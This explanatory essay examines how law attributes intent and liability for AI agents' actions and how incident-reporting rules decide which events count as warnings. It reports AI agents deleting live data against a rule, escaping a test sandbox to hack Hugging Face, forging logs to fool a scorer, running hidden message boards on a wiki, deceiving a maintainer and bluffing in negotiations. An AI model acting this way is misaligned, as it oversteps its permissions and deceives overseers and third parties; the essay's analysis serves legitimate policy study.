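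The presumption also gives "intend" a different meaning from the functional one. At PocketOS, the loss of live data was arguably a foreseeable result of deleting a storage volume. A court could therefore presume that the agent intended the loss, even if the agent expected to delete only a test copy. That may be a fair way to decide who pays, but it would misdescribe what the agent was pursuing.

### Gervais and Nay on attribution without personhood

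Gervais and Nay view intention differently but reach a similar result. They argue that the law has never judged intent solely by a person's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had seemed serious to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds.

They separate three layers that debates about AI tend to mix. Status is about whether a system is a legal person with rights. Attribution is about whose act something was for legal purposes, and with what intent. Governance covers the machinery for managing risk, such as regulation, insurance and compensation funds. A court can deal with attribution without giving the system any status. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

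- how far it chose its own actions and methods
- whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable the people in it

They tested some of this themselves. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a working server while the environment broke in various ways, and it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated licensing negotiations, pairs of agents always reached agreement, but they invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. A principal is generally liable for misrepresentations that an agent makes within its authority, so a firm using such a negotiator could be liable for its bluffs. The experiments are less relevant to cases like the garden firm's, because nobody had forbidden the agents to do what they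 did.

The first two factors are evidence of what a system was pursuing, while the other three are reasons to make a company explain itself or pay. An agent that types the wrong patient's name in a hospital has made the same kind of slip as one that types the wrong database's name at the garden firm, even though the slip is more dangerous in a hospital. Gervais and Nay accept that conduct could count as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one, so investigators should be careful about citing a ruling on intent as evidence of a model's aims.

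Gervais and Nay reject the objection that this sort of attribution amounts to personhood under another name. They argue that the act is charged to the human or company behind the system, and that the system gains no right to own property, make contracts or sue. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, for example, a federal appeals court treated an algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own expression, and the algorithm was not a defendant.

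But their method works only if someone can find the principal. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the modern corporation, have always acted through human officeholders who could legally be questioned and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. Like Gervais and Nay, she thinks personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite side. It argues that agents will split, merge and dissolve so quickly that courts will struggle to tell which one did the harm, as they once struggled with sprawling businesses until the corporation gave those businesses a registered name and assets to sue. Registration would help with agents run by established companies,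 but less with one like MJ Rathbun, whose operator chose to be anonymous.

### Hacking when nobody meant to hack

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains certain information. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

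Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on Hugging Face, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But that replacement also adds the missing element of intent. Courts can convict a company by imputing an employee's intent to it, but they have no established way to do this with software. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that no human at OpenAI or the other leading developers directed or even suggested the hacks. The Justice Department expects its prosecutors to prove that a defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present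 statute.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, distinguishes three situations. A user who tells an agent to break in has the required intent, and the agent is merely the tool. If a user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court may consider how foreseeable the break-in was. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, intent is much harder to prove, although ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could make it easier.

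Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which requires that the defendant believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May and June is good evidence of carelessness. On the published evidence, though, the advice to let the June run continue looks more like a bad misjudgement than wilful blindness.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks ignorance is no longer a believable defence, because only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents would do this. Courts have long used similar reasoning about dogs, whose owners may be strictly liable for a bite if they knew the animal was dangerous. This reasoning is persuasive in a claim for compensation, but it doesn't establish criminal intent, because knowing of a risk is not the same as knowing of a particular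 act. A company that digs a long tunnel may be almost certain that some worker will be hurt, but it does not intend the injury.

Knowing of a risk and taking it anyway is closer to recklessness, which Gervais and Nay would make the basis of criminal liability. They would focus on the decision to deploy a system without adequate safeguards. This could work for an offence such as manslaughter, which already covers reckless conduct in many places. It doesn't solve the problem with the CFAA, where recklessness about damage matters only if the access was intentional. Gervais and Nay also suggest new endangerment offences, which would punish people for knowingly exposing others to an unjustifiable risk, even if no harm followed. Such laws would have to be narrow to avoid deterring useful work, and Gervais and Nay think most cases belong in civil courts or with regulators.

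The same difficulty arises in Australia. According to a question quoted in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026), OpenAI told Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government health portal. It is unclear from the question what the agent's instructions were or whether any human expected the intrusion. Australia's Criminal Code requires intent to cause the access and knowledge that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors can prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture tolerated or led to the offence, and this might work against a developer that repeatedly let its agents escape. But they would still need to show that an employee, agent or officer of the company committed the physical act, and it is doubtful that software counts as one.

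Civil claims over computer access have gone further. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that shopped on Amazon with customers' own passwords. The judge granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission, even though the customers had given theirs. The order is on hold during an appeal. Perplexity's position differs from OpenAI's because Amazon says it had told Perplexity to stop. In September 2026 a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction rather than money, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California also bars civil defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously,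 though the injured party must still prove the rest of the claim.

New legislation could avoid the problem of intent. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was preparing a bill to make companies liable for their agents' attacks (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Congress was still divided in December. Democrats wanted new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing the old ones (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026).

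### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general problem in 2004 and called it a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and Matthias concluded that nobody could then justly be held responsible. An agent that hacks without being told to comes close to a legal example of this gap. But negligence law narrows the gap, because it can hold people to account for deciding to release an unpredictable machine.

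The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite error in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes, although reliance on automation had left them little practice in flying by hand. Amazon's engineer may have been in a similar position when the company attributed the deletion by Kiro to "user error". Both errors can occur in one incident if a company says nobody could have predicted the agent's choice and then disciplines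 whoever was on duty.

Zoe Porter and her co-authors offer a way to avoid both in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). They start from the statement "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" and distinguish four senses of "responsible": role, causal, liability and moral. Different parties can be responsible in different senses at once, so holding one responsible doesn't clear the others. They illustrate this with a fictional collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. The table applies the four senses to the garden firm's agent, which knowingly broke a rule to meet a deadline.

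| Sense | What it means | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Having the job of preventing such a loss | The IT department for permissions, the developer for training |
| Causal | Having made a difference to the outcome | The agent, the IT department, the developer and the employee who set the deadline |
| Liability | Having to pay or face a penalty | The firm, and perhaps the developer |
| Moral | Deserving blame | Anyone who knew of the danger and ignored it |

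If nobody knew of the danger, the last row may be nearly empty. That would leave a gap in moral responsibility, but the customers could still recover their losses. The crumple zone appears when people treat helping to cause harm as enough for blame. The employee's deadline helped to cause the deletion, but the employee had no reason to expect it. Distinguishing the senses keeps us from using the answer in one row as the answer in another, though it doesn't settle hard cases, such as how much the developer should pay.

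### The FTC chairman on tools and hammers

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that agents act independently. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him how existing law applied to the Australian intrusion. He said he would continue "to resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools", including the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own". In Bolt's longer quotation, he said that AI companies had announced that agents had broken loose, but that in many of these cases the audit trails would show "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct".

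Ferguson also said this was not the time for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, reportedly covering safety controls, consumer data and agents that left their test environments. The agency can act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid, without proving that a company meant harm. This makes its powers better suited to these incidents than the CFAA.

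Ferguson's factual claim is weaker than his legal one. It may be true of some incidents, though he did not say which ones he meant. It poorly describes the attack on Hugging Face, where the instructions limited the agents to a single flaw in a specified target. If OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face, the hacking statutes would be much easier to apply. Ferguson's legal claim doesn't depend on the factual one, because a company can be at fault for launching agents without adequate controls, whatever it told them to do. The comparison to a hammer is also misleading, because a hammer does not choose what it hits.

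### Does calling a system deceptive excuse its makers?

Ferguson's remarks are part of a wider complaint about words such as "deceived" and "went rogue". Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects that such words make software sound like "an employee who ignored company policy". Brinsa argues that deception implies a choice, and people tend to blame whoever made the choice. A report that a model deceived its testers therefore makes the company look like one of the victims, even though the company trained the model, granted its access and kept the records.

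Some evidence supports this effect. People who read Carro and Lagnado's stories about bank hacking saw the user as less of a cause when the AI had chosen the crime, but they did not see a careless developer as less of a cause.

A finding about behaviour is also separate from a finding of liability, which depends on what people owed one another. Engineers who discover that a lift's brake releases under a heavy load have found a fault in the lift, but this does not excuse the manufacturer. Likewise, evidence that a model deceives people can help to prove that its design was defective or that its developer should have warned customers.

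Gervais and Nay argue that ignoring a system's apparent intentions lets people escape responsibility. If the law treats an agent's behaviour as insignificant, each person involved can blame the system's autonomy. A court removes that excuse if it treats the behaviour as intentional and attributes it to the company.

Calling an agent a mere tool can also protect its maker. In 2024 Ferguson himself dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for how others might misuse it. OpenAI both made and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could not use the hammer comparison to shift responsibility to another user. At PocketOS, Anthropic had made the model but other companies put it to use, so Anthropic could say that somebody else had used the tool.

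The two findings are separate but connected, because a company may have been deceived by its own model. A developer that tested a model carefully could argue that it took reasonable care and that the model concealed the fault. That would be a real defence to negligence, though not to strict liability. It becomes less convincing as developers publish more evidence that their models mislead testers. Anthropic has already had to withdraw strong claims about its models' beliefs that relied on the models' own statements. A developer that now relied on such statements alone would have trouble showing that it had been careful.

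## How attribution rules decide which incidents count as warnings

Courts decide who pays for the harm an AI incident has caused, but developers and governments also need to know whether something similar could happen again on a larger scale. A warning shot is an incident that people take as evidence of a larger danger of the same kind, and that could therefore prompt action in time. The danger it reveals depends partly on whose act it was. If the garden machinery firm's agent emptied the customer table because it entered the wrong database name, other firms should check the credentials they have issued. If it emptied the table after restating the ban on doing so, everyone who uses the same model has reason to worry.

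### Catastrophes, warning signs and fire alarms

Sailors and soldiers fire warning shots to miss, so that the other side can still change course. Writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, borrowed the phrase but disagree about its meaning. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the term applies only to a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. No AI incident so far meets that definition. A "warning sign" there is any event that raises concern, whether an AI failure or a persuasive book. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that also creates common knowledge, so that people know others have noticed the danger too.

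*Preparing for a warning shot* uses "warning shot" more loosely, to mean a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential catastrophe. In early arguments about AI safety, people often assumed that no such display would come and that things would go from seemingly fine to lost very quickly. The essay describes that assumption as weaker now and recommends preparing for ambiguous warnings in particular.

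Defining a warning shot as a display of misalignment attributes the incident to the AI system in advance, because misalignment is a fault in the model. Under that definition, a company that blames its own test set-up would have to deny that there had been a warning. If a warning shot is instead anything people take as evidence of a larger danger, two people can agree on the events and still disagree about whether they were a warning. People can also see a danger that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Ambiguity is hard to avoid, since a warning shot does little damage compared with the danger it points to, and anyone can describe it as a minor fault, now fixed.

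### What companies must report

Governments usually learn what happens inside an AI company only if the company tells them. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, is meant to improve this. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

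- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- deception by a model, when it "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm, but the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading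 the control of its developer or user, or acting "with no meaningful human oversight" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). Its deadline will be stricter, giving a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). Illinois has also adopted the definition.

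The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. The definition, in Article 3 of the Act, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

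Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention deception, intent or loss of control. A code of practice sets more exact deadlines for the companies that sign it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Under the code, a company must report if it reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm, even indirectly. It can send its analysis of the root causes later, so it doesn't have to decide who acted before it reports.

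### The attack on Hugging Face under these rules

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only SB 53's deception clause could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every part of it uncertain.

At that point the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. This strengthens the case for deception but does not settle it, because the agents forged those entries to fool an automated scorer that OpenAI was not running. SB 53 does not define "deceptive", and a regulator would have to decide whether forging a log to mislead an imaginary scorer counts as a technique used "against the frontier developer". It arguably does, since people at OpenAI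 would read the same log.

The clause also leaves out much of what alarmed people about the attack. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a software flaw, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. Under SB 53, a developer may have to report an agent that forges a log but not one that openly breaks out of its test environment, unless the escape causes injury or a catastrophe.

California's AI law excludes deception from reporting only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test aimed to elicit hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment. Their reading is better, because under KQED's a company could avoid reporting deception in almost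 any test.

Arnold and Llerena think the condition on catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited. Attribution also matters most for this condition. If the attack came mainly from impossible tasks, disabled safeguards and a leaky package store, it shows little about how the model would behave elsewhere. If it came from a disposition that training rewarded, it suggests that the same model or its successors might do something similar with more at stake. The developer therefore has to judge whose act it was before it knows whether it must report the attack.

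Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it first. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), raises a similar concern when it describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 was supposed to ease the dilemma by generating evidence. But its 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a company "discovers" a critical safety incident, and a company that never examines its agents' motives is less likely to discover one. Companies benefit slightly less from ignorance under New York's "reasonable belief" standard.

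California officials decided that the attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke about two weeks before the evidence of forged records became public. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

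An earlier text of the RAISE Act, which Counsel Stack still carries although it has since been replaced, would have made the decision easier. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and the attack would clearly have qualified because OpenAI's prompt ruled out every method but one. An investigator can check the prompts to see what a user requested, whereas establishing deception requires evidence about the agent's aim. The earlier text also covered the critical failure of technical controls. Under either provision, the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, so the argument about what the attack demonstrated would have remained.

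In the EU, the main question is which model carried out the attack. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 covers only models already on it. OpenAI never released the internal model that ran about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. But the rest, perhaps 35 agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model is available in Europe and that its provider has duties under the Act. OpenAI could reply that the attack would have gone ahead without those agents. That may be true, but the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to make the reply risky.

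### The maintainer and the wiki

The attempted deception is clearer in the case of the Mythos 5 agent that invented a reviewer to get malicious code past a volunteer maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, told Out-Law that it had never seen such severe deception aimed at a real person without prompting. Yet the incident fits the legal definitions even less well. SB 53 covers deceptive techniques used against the developer, and the maintainer had no connection with Anthropic. The attempt also failed, and the institute found no resulting harm, so the incident would not count as serious under EU rules.

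SB 53 also requires the developer to report, although the institute ran the agent and held the records. A member of the public can send California a report, which the state "may" review but doesn't have to. In this case the public found out because the institute chose to publish.

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI called this misalignment, which attributes the behavior to the models. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so The Next Web could find no obvious deadline for reporting the incident. OpenAI still filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when the report arrived or which obligation it fell under.

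### Does a warning need the right culprit?

The worry that attribution rules can hide warnings rests on an argument like this:

1. A warning prompts action only if people recognise it.
2. People recognise an incident as a warning about AI systems only if they attribute the act to the model.
3. Present rules attribute acts to the model only on strong proof.
4. So some real warnings go on record as human error, and the action they should have prompted does not follow.

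OpenAI's own history supports the first premise. Staff saw signs of the message boards in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the boards or their significance.

Even an incident recognised as a warning may change little. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, pointed to the covid pandemic, which had not stopped the US government from funding virus research he considered dangerous. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of people sceptical about AI risk, who expected their estimate of the risk to rise only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent even after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. That is a large relative increase, and people may react differently to real deaths than to imagined ones. Still, the study suggests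 that better attribution alone would not change many sceptics' minds.

The second premise is the weakest, because harm alone can prompt action. After the PocketOS incident, Railway made deletions through its API reversible while people were still arguing about whether the agent, its operator or Railway was to blame. The EU's definition is also based on damage, not motives. An incident that everyone attributes to human error can also be an important warning if the error shows that AI companies cannot contain their own agents.

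Harm tends to prompt action against whatever people think caused it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. Scientists still have not settled where covid came from, so they might not be able to trace this pandemic to AI either. Governments would probably spend more on vaccines and laboratory safety, but might do nothing about AI. The essay adds that a severe pandemic could leave governments too burdened to govern AI while companies kept developing it. The deception of the maintainer did no damage, so its value as a warning depends entirely on what it shows about the model.

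People need to attribute an act to the model before they can treat it as a warning about the model's dispositions, but they do not need proof that the attribution is right. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when outsiders had little evidence about the agents' reasons beyond what the company had said. The explanation circulating at the time, that the agents wanted to steal the answers, turned out to be wrong for most of the agents.

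The third premise holds for SB 53's deception clause but not for many other rules. The EU's definition doesn't require proof of the model's aim, and the AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause of most of its incidents. But these looser rules don't distinguish mistakes from knowingly crossing a limit, so a warning can be recorded under "AI" and still be impossible to find among the other incidents.

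The conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. Some warnings about models' dispositions probably do get lost, because a rule requires proof that nobody has yet or because its criteria leave out the agent's aim. The number lost depends on the rule's error rates.

### Two rules applied to 100 incidents

Suppose agents are involved in 100 harmful incidents, and 12 of these originate with the model, meaning that a disposition to cross limits is the main reason for the act. The other 88 come from slips, vague requests, excessive permissions or outsiders. (These figures, and the error rates below, are invented.)

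A strict rule attributes an incident to the model only on explicit proof, such as a written admission that the agent knew it was out of bounds. It catches 30 per cent of the 12 and mislabels 1 per cent of the 88. A loose rule also accepts suggestive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to get around a block. It catches 80 per cent of the 12 and mislabels 15 per cent of the 88. The table gives the average results.

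| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly attributed to the model | 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 | 12 × 0.80 = 9.6 |
| Wrongly attributed to the model | 88 × 0.01 = 0.9 | 88 × 0.15 = 13.2 |
| Total flagged | 4.5 | 22.8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 42% |
| Model incidents missed | 8.4 | 2.4 |

A newspaper editor who has to defend each story would prefer the strict rule, since four out of five of its findings are correct. But the rule misses more than two-thirds of the incidents that originate with the model. Someone who read only its findings would think such incidents made up about 4 or 5 per cent of the total, when the true figure is 12 per cent.

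When a rule misses an incident caused by the model, the firm involved may narrow one credential while the developer keeps selling the same model to thousands of others. When an incident is wrongly attributed to the model, the developer looks for a disposition that isn't there, the firm may leave its broad credential in place, and a careless operator may escape blame. If most flags are wrong, as they would be under the loose rule, people may stop paying attention even to the correct ones.

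Let M be the cost of missing a model incident and F the cost of wrongly blaming the model. Moving from the strict rule to the loose one catches 6 more model incidents and adds about 12.3 false findings. The loose rule is therefore better if

6M > 12.3F

or, roughly, if a miss costs more than twice as much as a false finding. That seems likely for an incident that could have exposed a dangerous disposition in a widely used model, but unlikely for a deleted test file.

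Whether the loose rule is better depends heavily on how common model incidents are. If only 2 of the 100 incidents originated with the model, about 10 per cent of the loose rule's flags would be correct, and the rule would be justified only if a miss were nearly 14 times as harmful as a false finding. If 40 did, the loose rule would be better even if a miss were only half as harmful. Nobody knows the real proportion, and incident databases can't supply it because their coding rules decide many of the close cases in advance.

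Repetition makes the strict rule's misses less serious. If one disposition produces five incidents and the rule has a 30 per cent chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Relying on repetition assumes that the first few incidents are survivable and that the chances are independent. The second assumption fails if the rule requires a written admission and the model never writes down its reasons, because the rule will then miss every incident. Models with unreadable reasoning are also the ones for which a warning would be most useful.

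The two kinds of rule can also be used one after the other. Suppose the loose rule decides which incidents a company must report briefly and in confidence, and investigators with access to the logs and the model then examine the 23 or so that it flags. If they confirm 90 per cent of the real model incidents among them and 5 per cent of the others, they will end up with about 9.3 findings, 93 per cent of them correct. That is more than twice as many correct findings as the strict rule produces alone, with a smaller share of errors. This requires 23 investigations, and the investigators' mistakes must not simply repeat those of the first rule.

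Arnold and Llerena's proposals would have a similar effect. They want light reporting duties to cover any incident that is unexpected, shows advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or reveals a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. The narrow definitions in today's laws would apply only to more burdensome disclosures, and officials would have the power to investigate.

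A false finding does less harm when reports are confidential and kept separate from blame. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission already says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Too much confidentiality can also do harm. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires them to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Under these rules, a warning could reach the state without the public or other developers learning anything from it.

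### Readings of the summer's incidents

Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last clear one. The agents had focused on fooling a scorer, and she expects later ones could hide from people if they tried. She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants minimum standards that would remove models' motivation to cheat on tests, and rules that apply to every company.

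Cotra's view depends on attributing the attack to the agents' goals, and the agents' written admissions that they were out of bounds support that. The evidence for a larger danger is weaker, because the investigators did not study whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. An agent that will go to great lengths to pass a test may also have no interest in controlling the company that set it. Cotra argues that such an agent could still do great damage while trying to pass.

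Another view is that the way OpenAI ran the test explains most of what happened. People who hold this view can point to the disabled safeguards, the shared package store and the alerts that nobody acted on. OpenAI's early statements were partly consistent with it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* quotes the company as saying that its AI went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The UK AI Security Institute also listed five possible factors behind its own incident, including safeguards that it had switched off.

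Küsters first read the attack as ordinary reward hacking. He changed his mind partly because agents built another message board within two days of OpenAI's fixes, which suggests that poor test design was not the whole explanation. He still thinks that reward hacking describes the agents' motive, but he now sees an organisational failure as well. Some agents had openly recognised in their reasoning that they were doing something illegitimate, yet the first useful signs came from the behaviour of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such passages are easier to find after an attack, when staff know where to look, than during monitoring, when they have to be picked out from millions of runs without raising too many false alarms.

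Bad test design can be a warning too. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley quoted in Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, asked what the risks are "if this is the only way these tests can be configured". Developers switch off safeguards to find out what a model could do without them, and they will probably want to know this about every new model. KQED quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it needed better alignment as well as better protection and monitoring during tests, so OpenAI did not choose between the explanations.

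Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted involvement. This is evidence against the publicity stunt that some commentators suspected, according to Out-Law, because a model that can break into another company looks impressive. In the other case, a government body reported the deception after a student had publicly warned the maintainer. OpenAI's leaders also knew about the German wiki incident for weeks before saying anything, which is hard to reconcile with wanting publicity. Still, AI companies benefit from seeming to have powerful products, and DIGITAL SME notes that almost everything known about the attack comes from the company responsible for it. It is therefore more reasonable to doubt how companies describe their incidents than to suspect a stunt. Outside investigators with proper access could test those descriptions.

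### What companies and governments did

Many of the actions that followed were direct responses to the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its tests, cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

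OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* attributes the request to the attack on Hugging Face, which the law had failed to cover, and reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own safety rules because of the attack. After the wiki incident, the company called for industry standards on reporting such events and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. It also paused some work on its Astra model, but Fortune (2026) links that pause to the model's ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, not to the Hugging Face attack.

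In early September Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, joined other lawmakers in asking AI companies to agree on safety protocols among themselves. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) presents this as a response to the attack. Wiener also told Mission Local that the attack would have been covered by SB 1047, his broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits, which might have given someone other than OpenAI a chance to notice the message boards in May. Mission Local also mentions a letter calling for slower development, signed by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, but does not say that the attack prompted it.

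None of these actions required agreement on why the agents attacked, which counts against the idea that people must attribute an act to the model before they respond to it. But most of the actions concern disclosure, security and the companies' conduct. Lawmakers have given less attention to Cotra's main proposal, which is to change what models are motivated to do. One exception is Representative Ro Khanna, who told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he called "the exact issue" behind the incident. Khanna and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and he does not regret doing so.

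From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. On the state's current reading of the law, the attack on Hugging Face does not qualify for the summary.
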